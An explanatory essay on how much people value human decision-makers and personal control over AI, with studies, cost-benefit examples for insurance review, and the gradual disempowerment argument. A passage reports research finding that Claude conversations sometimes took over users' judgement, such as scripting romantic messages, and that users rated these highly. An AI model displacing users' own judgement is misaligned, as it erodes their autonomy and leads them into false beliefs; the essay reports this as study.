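If Marta's insurer tells callers they can press 0 for a person, it can count how many want one but not how strongly they want one, because callers give up nothing by pressing 0. To measure that, researchers have to see how much money, time or quality people will give up. Some have measured the wish to make a decision oneself, and others the wish to have a human make it instead of a machine. Marta could have one wish without the other. She might insist on picking her own builder but not care whether an adjuster or an AI system works out the payment.

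### Paying to decide for oneself

People usually want the right to decide because it gets them a better result. A driver who chooses the route can avoid a road she knows is slow. To find out whether people also value deciding for its own sake, researchers have to measure that practical advantage and subtract it.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, did so in two stages. In the first, one player had the right to choose a project and decide how much effort to put into it. More effort cost money but made success more likely. The player could keep this right or hand it to a second player, and had to state the minimum effort the second player must make for them to hand it over. At exactly that level of effort, the first player treated keeping the right and handing it over as equally good.

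Each option then amounted to a lottery, with a known chance of a known payment. In the second stage, the first player saw the two lotteries with no decision attached and named the guaranteed sum they considered equal in value to each. On average, players valued the lottery that came from handing over the decision 16.7% more highly, whereas someone who cared only about money would have valued both equally. If the lottery from keeping the decision was worth £10 to them, they would hand the decision over only once the other lottery was worth about £11.67. Dislike of risk can't explain the difference, because the same person valued both lotteries.

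In *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014), participants could bet either that they would answer one quiz question correctly or that a partner would answer another correctly. They separately estimated the chance of each. A participant who gives herself a 60% chance and her partner 66%, but still bets on herself, gives up about 9% of her expected winnings. Participants bet on themselves in 64.9% of decisions, compared with the 56.4% that would have maximised their expected winnings by their own estimates. The average participant was willing to give up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings to keep control.

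People who overrate their own knowledge will bet on themselves even if they don't care about control. In the 2012 working paper of *The Control Premium*, participants chose to control their own payoff 20% more often than hypothetical players with accurate beliefs who wanted only money would have. Only 34% of that excess had to come from a preference for control, and overconfidence explained some of the rest. A customer who insists on choosing her own settlement may therefore be overrating her judgement as well as valuing control.

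Neither experiment involved AI or large sums, and both measured what people would pay to keep a decision of their own. Marta wouldn't be deciding her own claim with either an adjuster or an AI system, so the control premium is weak evidence of what she would pay for an adjuster. It is more relevant to what she would pay to choose between a cash settlement and a repair by the insurer's builder.

### Choosing between a person and an algorithm

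The law professors Derek Bambauer and Michael Risch asked about 4,000 people whether they would want a person or an algorithm to decide something that affected them. They summarise the results in *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*, which Brookings published before ChatGPT came out. Each respondent imagined one of four situations: winning a coffee-shop gift card, applying for a bank loan, seeking a place in a trial of a promising treatment, or facing a traffic fine of several hundred dollars. The researchers randomly assigned each respondent a person or an algorithm, gave details such as the cost, speed and accuracy of each, and let respondents switch.

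Overall, 52.2% chose the algorithm. For the gift card, 56.4% did, but for the traffic fine, 56% chose a person. Bambauer and Risch conclude that people want a human more as the stakes rise. The bank loan doesn't fit this conclusion well, because 58.4% chose the algorithm even though a loan usually involves more money than a traffic fine. People may particularly want a human when they are accused of something, since a human can listen to an excuse and let them off.

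The randomly assigned starting point had a larger effect than the difference between a gift card and a fine. Of the respondents who started with the algorithm, 62% kept it, while 42% of those who started with a person switched to the algorithm. An insurer that starts customers with AI and offers a human on request should therefore expect fewer of them to choose a human than if it started them with a human and offered AI, even if their preferences were the same.

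Price had a similarly large effect. When the algorithm was cheaper or paid more, 61% chose it, compared with 43% when the two cost or paid the same. A clear price advantage also raised the share who chose an error-prone algorithm over a person of unknown accuracy, from 26% when both cost the same to 42%. The summary doesn't include the size of discount needed to change people's minds, so it doesn't show how much they would pay for a human.

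Part of the apparent preference for people is a guess that they make fewer mistakes. 65% of respondents chose the person when they had no information about accuracy, but they split almost evenly when they knew both options were equally accurate.

### Trading control for better results

*Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) reports three experiments, with about 210 people each, that separated the wish for a human from the wish for control. Participants compared a human expert with an algorithm. Each either left the final decision to the participant or acted automatically, and each offered either good or poor results. Participants rated their preference from 1 (definitely the human) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

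The table shows how much of the variation in these ratings came from each feature. The ranges cover the separate effects of changing the human's offer and changing the algorithm's.

| Experiment | Better or worse results | Final say or none |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined investment returning 3% or 21% | 20–26% | 1–2% |
| Real investment of £1, with the same forecast returns | 21–25% | Under 1% |
| Imagined dating service with 75% or 95% accurate matches | 8–10% | 13–15% |

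In the investment experiments, participants showed no clear preference between the human and the algorithm. They cared a great deal about returns and slightly about having the final say, but the preference for having the final say was no longer detectable when the investment was real. In dating, participants slightly preferred a human matchmaker if everything else was equal, but they cared more about keeping the final say. When only the algorithm let them approve the match, their average rating was 5.55, well towards the algorithm's end of the scale.

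People may still value control when real money is involved. The two forecast returns on a £1 investment differed by only 18p, and few people would care much about supervising a decision that small. That difference was also large as a percentage, so the final say might have counted for more if the choice had been between returns of 9% and 10%. Schaap and colleagues didn't ask people to put a price on control, so their results show only how the features compared at the levels the researchers chose.

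### When people choose with real consequences

In *Ruled by Robots* (2024), Marina Chugunova and Wolfgang Luhan had participants earn money and then choose whether a human or an algorithm would redistribute it between them and another participant. More than 60% chose the algorithm, and a wish to avoid a biased human didn't explain the choice. But participants rated decisions more favourably when a human had made them, so people may choose AI and still be less content with what it decides.

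The largest test, reported in *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), involved about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines. A recruitment company randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with a voice AI system, or a choice of the two. Of those who could choose, 78% picked the AI. Applicants assigned to the AI also received 12% more job offers than those assigned to a human.

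These applicants had a job at stake, so their choices are more informative than answers about a hypothetical gift card. But human recruiters still made every hiring decision, so applicants who chose the AI gave up only a conversation with a human. Some may have chosen it because it could interview them sooner or at a better time. Marta could reasonably make a similar choice and describe her leak to an AI system at midnight, as long as a human adjuster decided her claim.

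People sometimes prefer a human to a machine when the offer is real rather than hypothetical. Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge (2019) offered students a free stress assessment, and fewer signed up when a computer would carry it out than when a person would, although the two were equally accurate. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, they attribute this to a fear that AI will overlook what is unusual about a patient. Mark Pezzo and Jason Beckstead replied in 2020 that patients prefer AI when it is better than the human. Both can be right, since a patient may prefer a human when accuracy is equal but choose AI when its diagnosis is more accurate.

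### Advice from a banker and an AI

Human involvement can also be valuable if it makes people more willing to act on good advice. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) tested this with one of Germany's largest savings banks. First, 27 bankers assessed personal loans as possible investments. An AI model helped by predicting which borrowers would default, but the bankers made the final decisions. Their recommendations were three percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could be due to chance.

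Customers visiting two branches then received money to invest in ten of these loans. They made their own decisions first, saw advice and decided again. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. The first got advice from the AI alone, and the second got advice from a banker working with the AI. The third got the same advice as the second, but with only the banker named as its source. The AI's recommendations and the banker's were each right for seven of the ten loans.

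Customers followed the advice more closely when a banker was involved, particularly for riskier loans, and they earned more as a result. They followed it about equally whether or not they knew the banker had used AI. A further online experiment suggested that the banker's involvement increased their emotional trust without making them think the advice was better.

Yang and colleagues did not let customers choose the source of their advice or ask them to pay for it, so the study does not measure willingness to pay. It suggests that people may benefit from a human's involvement even when the human does not make the advice more accurate. The same trust in a human could cost them money if the advice were bad, and a bank could exploit it by putting a banker's name on advice that no banker had properly checked.

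### What people would hand over to AI agents

AI agents can now book a trip or cancel a subscription without a person carrying out each step. In November, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) reported in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* how much of this work people want to hand over. They surveyed 289 American adults about 45 tasks in nine areas of life. Each person considered one task from each area and said how much of it they would want an AI to do, assuming it could do the whole task.

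People wanted the AI to do the entire task in 15% of answers, none of it in 16%, and part of it in the rest. They were most willing to hand over all of a communication task (25% of answers), followed by travel (21%). For mental health and emotional support, they wanted the AI to do none of the task in 32% of answers.

People said they would pay a median of $10 once or $5 a month for an automated version. In 29% of answers, the one-time amount was zero. These amounts are for having AI do the work, so they don't show what people would pay to keep a human. Someone who answered zero may dislike the idea of automation, expect it to be free, or not mind doing the task themselves.

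How much people wanted AI to do something was also a poor guide to how much they would pay for it. Travel had the highest average preference for automation, but its median single payment was only $5, the same as for mental health. Workplace tasks had the highest median, $15, although people wanted less automation there than in most other areas. People who trusted AI more were more likely to offer some money, but among those who offered money, trust made no clear difference to the amount. People who expected AI to save them money were more likely to pay and willing to pay more.

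Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people favour "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the work while a person keeps authority over important decisions. One participant wanted an AI to act "autonomously" but wanted to "approve and review major changes". Another wanted it to find an appointment time but ask before confirming. The survey's other answers give this conclusion some support, because people trusted a human working with AI about as much as a human alone, and both more than AI alone.

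However, when people described in their own words how the AI should do a task, only 8.8% of usable answers explicitly kept the right to review, approve or override what it did. In 48% they asked it to do the task or produce the result, and in 66% they asked it for help or suggestions. The 8.8% may be too low, because nobody asked them directly whether they wanted the final say, many may take it for granted, and those who wanted no AI involvement never saw the question. Even so, the wish to keep final authority is less firmly established than the paper's conclusion suggests. The participants were also unusually comfortable with AI, and 62% described their attitude to it as positive.

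### Advisers and delegates in a negotiation

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, February 2026) tested a similar preference in a game with measurable results. The experiment had 243 people play three bargaining games in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. In one game an AI "Advisor" suggested offers, in another a "Coach" commented on players' draft offers, and in the third a "Delegate" could make the trades itself. All three used the same AI model, which was better at the game than people were. Players could also ignore the AI and act for themselves on any turn.

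44% of players liked the Advisor best and only 19% the Delegate, but only the Delegate significantly increased the group's total gains. Offers written by the AI created more value than players' own offers in all three games. With the Advisor and the Coach, players often changed or ignored what the AI proposed and so lost much of the benefit.

It is uncertain how much each player lost by keeping control instead of using the Delegate. The evidence that players who used it gained more themselves was only suggestive. Much of the benefit went to others, since the Delegate's offers raised the gains of players acting without AI by 21.6%. A player who turned it down may therefore have given up little of her own money while leaving the other two worse off. Any figure for what players would personally pay to keep control would leave out this loss to others. Some players may also have enjoyed the bargaining,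 which the Delegate would have done for them.

### How long people say they would wait

Surveys about customer service suggest that people strongly prefer to deal with a human. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), an analysis of a bill on access to human agents, cites a survey of 594 consumers in which 81% said they would rather wait at least a minute for a live person than deal with an AI assistant immediately. The figures come from a 2024 article by Ori Faran, whose company, Callvu, sells customer-service software.

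Far fewer people were willing to wait more than five minutes. Of the 81%, 12% would wait more than five minutes but less than eleven (about 10% of everyone surveyed), and 16% would wait eleven minutes or more (about 13% of everyone). The rest, about 58% of everyone surveyed, would wait between one and five minutes. The average wait to reach a person at HMRC, the British tax authority, is eleven minutes, so going by their answers, most of these respondents would prefer an AI assistant to a typical call there.

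For someone who values their time at £12 an hour, waiting five minutes for a human is like paying £1, and waiting eleven minutes is like paying £2.20.

People sometimes wait much longer than they say they would. In January 2025, callers who stayed on hold for the US Social Security Administration waited an average of 1 hour 40 minutes. Their income could depend on the call, and many probably had a question that automation couldn't answer. How long people will wait for a human depends heavily on the problem and on what else could solve it, so a single figure for all customer service is of little use.

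### Readers who marked down AI stories but paid the same

In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) compared people's opinions with what they would give up. They had 654 Americans read the first part of a short story about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. GPT-4 had written it in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half of the participants learned that AI had written it, and the other half believed that Brown had.

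The researchers stopped participants partway through and asked for the most they would pay from a 50-cent bonus to read the ending. They also asked how many minutes, up to six, participants would spend typing out text for it. A computer then picked either money or time and drew an amount at random. Participants who had offered at least that amount got the ending and gave up the amount drawn, not what they had offered. The others gave up nothing and didn't get to read the ending.

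This method gives people a reason to bid honestly. Suppose the ending is worth 20 cents to a reader. If she bids 40 cents and the price is 30, she has to pay more than the ending is worth to her. If she bids 10 and the price is 15, she misses an ending she would have paid for. Bidding 20 avoids both mistakes.

Participants who thought AI had written the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower. They found it less authentic, less atmospheric and less deserving of publication. But their average bids differed from the other group's by only 0.2 cents and 0.04 minutes, or between 1% and 2%, and both differences could easily be due to chance. The two groups also spent about the same amount of time reading.

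After bidding, 36.6% of participants said they would have paid more for a story by a human than for one by AI. Those in this group who had been told about the AI rated the story half a standard deviation lower than those who hadn't. They still bid about the same, so the preference they stated a few minutes later evidently hadn't affected their bids.

This does not prove that readers place no value on human authors. Participants were already partway into a story and may have wanted to know how it ended. They might have been less willing to start an AI-written story, or to pay £15 for a book of them. They also bid in private, while some people buy human-made things partly so that others can see them do it. The bids are precise enough to rule out a large effect on this choice, but not a small one.

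Even opinions that favour AI can fail to predict behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. They preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither changed how they split the money.

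### Why stated and real choices differ

Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay. It arises partly because people don't have to give up anything else to make an imaginary payment, so they think little about their budget. Many also want to give an answer that reflects well on them, such as saying they would pay to support human workers. Others have never faced the choice and have to guess. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, one respondent valued automating a single everyday task at $200,000.

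In *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (2005), James Murphy and colleagues pooled 28 studies that compared stated and real payments for the same goods. The typical stated amount was 1.35 times the real one, but in some studies it was many times higher, so dividing a survey answer by 1.35 may not give the real payment. If Marta says she would pay £12 for a claim service with an adjuster and £9 for one with AI, that division would reduce the adjuster's apparent premium from £3 to about £2.20.

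That correction assumes she exaggerates both amounts equally. If she mainly wants to sound loyal to human workers, she will exaggerate only the £12, and the true premium could be zero. The readers in Abel and Johnson's experiment who claimed to value human writing more seem to fit this pattern.

Surveys can also understate how much people value a human. Someone who imagines an AI system that works may say she would never pay to avoid it, then pay £10 to do so after it misunderstands her for the third time. Studies of real choices have a different weakness, because researchers can usually afford only small stakes. A reader using a 50-cent bonus to bid for a story's ending has much less reason to care about a human than a patient awaiting a diagnosis. The Philippine job interviews avoid both problems, but the applicants didn't have to pay for either option.

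Marta's insurer could learn more by randomly offering new customers a policy that guarantees a human adjuster at no extra cost, for £5 more a year or for £15 more, and seeing how many accept at each price. The results would depend partly on what customers can afford, and whether the results should decide policy is a separate question. The insurer would also have to describe both services accurately, because if customers underestimated the AI's accuracy, their choices would reflect that mistake as well as their wish for a human.

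The table compares the main studies. Only the first two put a price on keeping control. The only study that used real payments to compare how much people value human and AI work found no clear difference.

| Study | Setting | Stakes | Price or choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartling and colleagues | Keeping a decision or handing it to another person | Real laboratory earnings | 16.7% premium for deciding |
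| Owens and colleagues | Betting on oneself or a partner | Real quiz winnings | 8–15% of expected earnings |
| Brookings | Person or algorithm in four situations | Imagined | 52.2% chose the algorithm |
| Schaap and colleagues | Human or algorithm as investor | Real, £1 | Final say had no detectable effect |
| Schaap and colleagues | Human or algorithm as matchmaker | Imagined | Final say mattered more than accuracy |
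| Chugunova and Luhan | Redistributing earnings | Real earnings | Over 60% chose the algorithm |
| Jabarian and Henkel | Job interviews | A real job | 78% chose AI |
| Yang and colleagues | Investment advice at a bank | Real money from the researchers | Customers followed advice more with a banker involved |
| Wheeler and colleagues | AI agents for everyday tasks | Imagined | Median of $10 once or $5 a month for automation |
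| Zhu and colleagues | Help with bargaining | Gains in a trading game | 44% preferred the Advisor, 19% the Delegate |
| Callvu's survey | Customer service | Imagined | 81% would wait a minute or more, 13% at least eleven |
| Abel and Johnson | Ending of a short story | Real, up to 50 cents or six minutes' work | No significant difference between human and AI |

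## How can the costs be weighed against convenience?

Suppose Marta's insurer runs that experiment and finds that its average customer would pay £5 a year for a human adjuster. To decide whether to keep its adjusters, the insurer would still have to count the wrong refusals they would correct, the new mistakes they would make and the hours customers would spend waiting for them. Some consequences won't appear in its figures, and some people argue that certain decisions should never depend on such a comparison.

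### What to compare

Human involvement is worth its cost when

errors prevented + value of control > extra waiting + extra price + human error

Each term is an amount of money for the same group of decisions, compared with letting AI decide alone.

- Errors prevented are the AI's mistakes that a person corrects, multiplied by the harm each would have done.
- The value of control is what people would give up to have a person decide, or to decide for themselves, even if the result were the same.
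- Extra waiting is the added hours multiplied by the value of an hour, including hours lost by others in the queue.
- Extra price is the added cost of staff, whoever ends up paying it.
- Human error is the number of correct decisions that the person wrongly reverses, multiplied by the harm of each.

A comparison of costs and benefits can easily count the same thing twice. If a customer would pay $5 for a human adjuster, but $4 of that is because she expects a more accurate result, only the remaining $1 counts as the value of control. Similarly, if an insurer passes its wage bill on to customers through higher premiums, the comparison should include either the wages or the premium increase, not both.

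The harm an error does can differ from the sum in dispute. When an insurer pays a claim it had wrongly refused, the money comes from the company and its other customers, so much of the claimant's gain is their loss. The refusal does harm because it leaves one household to bear a loss it had paid to share with thousands of others. The household may, for example, borrow at a high rate to replace a damaged floor, or live without one.

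### An invented example with 1,000 claims

In a hypothetical example, an American insurer's AI decides 1,000 claims and wrongly refuses 20. A human reviewer would correct half of the wrong refusals they saw. Each review costs $10, made up of $7 in staff time and 15 minutes of the customer's time, valued at $12 an hour.

If the insurer reviews every claim, it spends $10,000 to correct 10 refusals, or $1,000 each. If it reviews claims only on request, 100 people might ask, including 16 of the 20 whom the AI wrongly refused. The insurer would then spend $1,000 to correct 8 refusals, or $125 each. Each correction costs less because customers who were wrongly refused are more likely to ask for a review. Wrong refusals make up 16% of the claims reviewed on request, compared with 2% of all claims.

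The insurer could also review every refusal. If the AI refuses 150 claims, this costs $1,500 and corrects 10 refusals, an average of $150 each. That is $500 more than review on request for two more corrections, so those two cost $250 each. Reviewing the 850 approved claims as well would cost $8,500 more and correct no wrong refusals, though it might catch some wrong payments.

The best arrangement depends on how much harm a wrong refusal does. The table shows the value of the corrections minus the cost of the reviews.

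| Harm from each wrong refusal | Review on request | Review every refusal | Review every claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | −$600 | −$1,000 | −$9,500 |
| $200 | +$600 | +$500 | −$8,000 |
| $2,000 | +$15,000 | +$18,500 | +$10,000 |

For a lost parcel, the insurer would do best with no review. Review on request is best when the harm is between $125 and $250, and above $250 the insurer should review every refusal. Reviewing every claim is never the best choice here, though it beats no review when the stakes are high.

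These figures leave out human error and the value people place on control, and either can change the answer. If each of the 100 people who ask for a review would pay $6 to have a person hear them, whatever the outcome, review on request breaks even at a harm of $50.

If the reviewer also wrongly reverses 4% of correct refusals, and a wrong payment does as much harm as a wrong refusal ($2,000), review on request becomes the better option, worth about $8,300 against $8,100 for reviewing every refusal. Reviewing every refusal does worse because most of the extra claims it covers are invalid. If a wrong payment does only half as much harm, because thousands of customers share the cost, reviewing every refusal is better again, at $13,300 against $11,600. The insurer therefore can't choose between the two without judging how much worse a wrong refusal is than a wrong payment.

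Review costs less per correction when AI makes many mistakes. In 2013 the US state of Michigan began using a system called MiDAS to find fraud in unemployment claims. Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* reports that MiDAS had flagged 40,195 claims as fraudulent by 2015, and that about 85% of these accusations were false. A reviewer who corrected half of the false accusations would have cost about $24 per correction at the invented insurer's prices. But review would not have made the system acceptable, because about 44% of the accusations were still false when people made decisions with MiDAS.

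### The people who never ask

Four of the 20 people with wrong refusals never ask for a review. They may not know that the refusal was wrong or that they can challenge it, or they may not have time. A reviewer would have helped two of the four.

Some people intend to appeal but never do. Present bias is a tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now, so people's actions differ from their plans. Suppose an appeal over a broken lamp takes £10 worth of effort and brings an average gain of £15 a month later. A customer who counts anything in the future at 60% of its value sees the gain as worth £9 today, which is less than the £10 of effort, so she puts the appeal off. When she thinks about doing it next week, both amounts are in the future, so she counts the effort as £6 and the gain still as £9, and plans to appeal. She could make the same plan every week until the deadline passes.

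In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) thinks that wealth, knowledge and social class are likely to influence who appeals. He also expects some people to appeal against correct refusals and win. The essay in Psyche applies this argument to exam grades. In 2020 the International Baccalaureate cancelled its final exams and estimated students' grades from coursework and past results. If such estimates favoured students at wealthy schools, better-off families would probably still appeal more often, and nobody would appeal against a grade that was too high. Appeals could then widen the gap between richer and poorer students. Neither work includes data on how often this happens.

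Both prefer audits, which check how a system performs as a whole. In the invented example, 50 customers accept their refusals, and 8% of those refusals are wrong. If the insurer handles 1,000 claims a month and reviews 25 of these unchallenged refusals each month, it spends $3,000 a year. Those reviews should include about 24 wrong refusals, of which the reviewer would recognise 12. Suppose these 12 reveal a fault in how the AI reads photographs, and repairing it prevents 5 of the 20 wrong refusals each month. Excluding the cost of the repair, the insurer would pay $50 for each error it prevented over the next year, far less than it pays for corrections on request.

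### How the figures change over time

The example assumes that the reviewer's skill, the supply of adjusters and the number of decisions stay the same, but using AI can change all three over several years.

Buijsman and colleagues point out that people who rely on AI can lose confidence in their own judgement, even if they lose no skill, and so hesitate to reject advice they should reject. If the share of wrong refusals that the reviewer corrects fell from a half to a quarter, each correction on request would cost $250 instead of $125. A manager who saw that figure might conclude that human review was never worth much, although the company's use of AI had helped to make the reviewer less effective.

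Human service can also become harder to find for people who still want it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which companies and workers stop investing in a skill because they expect AI to take it over. Fewer people would then train as adjusters, even while adjusters still handled some claims better than AI. Customers who stay with human service also pay more or wait longer once others have left, because small teams need more staff per call.

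An organisation may make more decisions when each one costs less. Huq describes human involvement as friction on the use of state power, which may be good or bad depending on what the state is doing. With armed drones, he suggests, there may be a duty to keep a person in charge of each strike if doing so reduces the number of strikes without harming the war effort. After Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, the agency's revenue, which included large fines for fraud, rose from $3 million to $69 million. A calculation based on a fixed 1,000 claims would have left out this increase in accusations.

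Holding anyone responsible can also become harder. *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), an article on the Australian public law blog AUSPUBLAW, describes Nevada's plan to cut the time for a ruling on unemployment benefits from three hours to five minutes. An AI system would read the hearing transcript and evidence and draft a recommendation. A human referee would then sign or revise it, and the state would investigate any disagreement. People without an income could get an answer sooner. But disagreeing would take more work than signing, because the referee would have to rewrite the ruling and prompt an investigation. A claimant who later asks why she lost may find that the person who signed the ruling never worked through the reasons for it.

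### When everyone's choice makes everyone worse off

Economists usually measure what a product is worth to people by how much they would have to be paid to give it up while everyone else keeps it. That method goes wrong when a product makes life worse for people who don't use it. A student may stay on Instagram mainly because leaving would cut her off from her friends. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) explain in a working paper that people without social media can face social exclusion. The payment she would need to leave includes compensation for exclusion that Instagram's popularity causes.

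In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with real incentives to measure whether TikTok and Instagram made college students better off. By the usual measure, both platforms benefited their users. After accounting for the harm to non-users, the researchers found that both made people worse off. Some active users would have preferred the platform not to exist. The researchers call this a product market trap, because nobody can escape it by quitting on their own.

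Customers could become trapped in an AI service that leaves them worse off, as a made-up example shows. An insurer has 100 customers. A policy with human adjusters is worth $30 a year to each of them, after subtracting its price. That value falls by 20 cents for every customer who leaves, because a smaller team costs more per claim and answers more slowly. A policy that uses only AI is worth $20, also after subtracting its price. At first nobody wants to switch. But if a temporary discount leads more than 50 customers to switch, the human policy becomes worth less than $20 and the rest follow. For the last customer to switch, the human policy is worth only $10.20, so she would pay up to $9.80 to have the AI policy instead. Researchers who surveyed customers at that point would conclude that the AI policy had made them better off by $9.80 each, when they are $10 worse off than at the start.

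Nobody has shown that customer service works this way. Being left out by friends is probably much worse than waiting longer for an adjuster, and students on social media are unlike people making insurance claims. And if customers with simple problems move to AI while the insurer keeps the same number of adjusters, Marta will reach one sooner. The trap forms only if the company cuts enough staff to make human service worse for the customers who still use it.

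Present bias can make such a trap harder to avoid, because AI saves time immediately, while the loss of a human alternative may come years later. Huq cites research on privacy in which people accepted small immediate rewards for a possible "permanent negative annuity in the future". They also valued their privacy differently depending on whether they were asked what they would pay to protect it or what they would accept to give it up. People might treat control over decisions the same way. If so, a single survey of what they would pay for it would be a poor guide to how much they value it.

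### Conversations that people rate highly

Companies often use satisfaction ratings to judge whether customers value control. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be careful with these ratings. The researchers classified 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from a week in December 2025, using AI to protect users' privacy. The two lead authors worked at Anthropic.

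The researchers looked for conversations that could lead users to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. In some of these conversations, Claude wrote the full text of romantic messages and told the user how many hours to wait before sending them. The user sent them with little or no change and came back for more.

Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Moderate or severe cases occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in fewer than 1% of those about software development. These figures measure the potential for harm, because the researchers usually couldn't see what a user valued or did afterwards. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief, and in 0.018%, signs that a user had acted against their own values.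 Both are probably underestimates, because few people return to a chatbot to say they regret its advice.

The ratings come from a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations in which users gave a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average when there were signs, often expressions of regret, that users had gone on to act or judge against their own values. But users who had adopted false beliefs still gave higher ratings than average, perhaps because they didn't know the beliefs were false. Ratings therefore seem to reflect a loss of control only when people notice it.

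AI developers train preference models on ratings and similar feedback to predict which answers people will like, then use these models to steer an assistant towards those answers. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 prompts written to invite answers that take over a user's judgement. When they chose the answer that the model scored highest from up to 32 for each prompt, the share of answers that took over the user's judgement did not substantially rise or fall.

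The study can't show that users would have been happier with different answers, because nobody rated two versions of the same conversation. People who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't. The researchers suggest that the high ratings could reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others. If so, a company that forced users to think everything through would be ignoring what they want.

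### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that many small, reasonable decisions to use AI could add up to a permanent loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state. Two of these researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on the study of Claude conversations.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, but more because they need people to run them. Wages make up about 60% of the US economy, and workers spend them on what they want, so companies make those things. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives them a reason to educate people and keep them reasonably content. If AI did most of this work, companies and governments could do well while most people did badly. The paper gives the example of states that get most of their revenue from oil,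 which are often less accountable to their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them.

Using one system to correct another can move the problem instead of solving it. For example, if a government taxed AI companies to pay people who had lost their jobs, those people would depend on a government that no longer needed them.

Competition makes it hard to limit the use of AI. A company that keeps strict human oversight may lose business to one that gives AI more authority, and a country that limits AI may fall behind its rivals. Marta's insurer could weigh the costs and convenience honestly, decide to keep its adjusters, and still go bankrupt. Individuals face a similar pressure. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some parts of culture may one day be accessible only through AI, much as people now need lawyers to deal with the legal system.

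If this argument is right, weighing each decision separately will miss the largest cost, the loss of influence. Replacing the adjusters at one insurer has no visible effect on how a country is governed, so that insurer counts the loss as zero. The next insurer does the same, as does every hospital and public office that follows.

The argument is a chain of predictions, and the paper doesn't estimate how likely each one is. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people steadily lose influence. AI has improved very quickly since Kulveit and colleagues' paper appeared, which makes the assumption about AI progress easier to accept. But people could keep political power after losing economic power, for instance if voters acted early enough to secure it. Kulveit and colleagues recognise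 that the outcome is uncertain, and propose measuring it by AI's share of the economy and of major company decisions, among other figures.

The argument also gives little support to human review of every decision, because a reviewer who signs whatever the AI proposes preserves no human influence. Kulveit and colleagues list mandatory human oversight of critical decisions as a remedy, but expect it to be mostly a stopgap. The more value a rule sacrifices, the more companies gain by evading it, and countries that adopt it alone may lose ground to those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues put more hope in measures such as faster and more representative democratic processes, but say nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan.

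### Reasons to trust people's own choices

Any of these hidden costs can become an excuse to overrule people. A customer who lets AI settle a $60 claim may have better things to do, and anyone who calls her choice present bias should have evidence that she will regret it. Sharma and colleagues similarly point out that someone who relies on satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars has lost a skill but can still go where they want. Deferring to someone else's judgement can also be sensible, as when a patient follows a doctor's advice.

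An insurer can often help people with present bias without limiting anyone's choice. It could send a reminder a week after a refusal, allow a year for appeals, or keep the appeal form to one page. These measures cost little and don't slow down customers who are content with the AI's answer.

Handing over a task can also give people more control over things that matter more to them, as Buijsman and colleagues argue. Kulveit and colleagues accept a version of this, since they propose developing AI delegates that argue for people's interests. Such a delegate might help the four customers who never ask for a review. But if appealing took no effort, the other refused customers would probably appeal too. Review on request would then become review of every refusal and cost $1,500 instead of $1,000, because requests would no longer help the insurer tell strong claims from weak ones.

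Delay can seriously harm people who need help. Suppose the 1,000 claims are for unemployment benefit, and a week's wait costs each claimant $30 in late fees and borrowing. If an official has to check every claim before anyone is paid, and this takes a week, the delay adds $30,000 to the $10,000 cost of the reviews, so each of the 10 corrections costs $4,000. If the AI pays the 850 approved claims at once and only the 150 refusals wait for a check, each correction costs $600. Valuing the wait by the hour would miss most of this harm, because an unemployed person may have plenty of time but no money for rent.

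The law professor Cary Coglianese makes the same point in *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) about American agencies where people can wait years for a human decision. Coglianese expects many people to prefer an automated service to a slow and perfunctory human one. eBay customers who use its automated dispute system, he notes, are apparently more inclined to return than those who never have a dispute.

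Following a public preference for human decisions can also make a service less effective. Huq describes how Flint, Michigan, had a highly effective AI tool for predicting which water pipes were defective. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city went back to having people choose where to dig, and a far smaller share of the pipes they picked were defective. Residents gained more say over the work, but some probably waited longer for safe pipes.

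### Decisions that should have no price

Some people reject weighing costs against convenience for certain decisions. If a company saves a million customers 10 cents each by no longer hearing appeals, the $100,000 total could outweigh a grave injustice to one person. Rights exist partly to prevent that trade. Someone facing prison, for example, doesn't have to show that her trial is worth more than it costs, or that she would pay for it.

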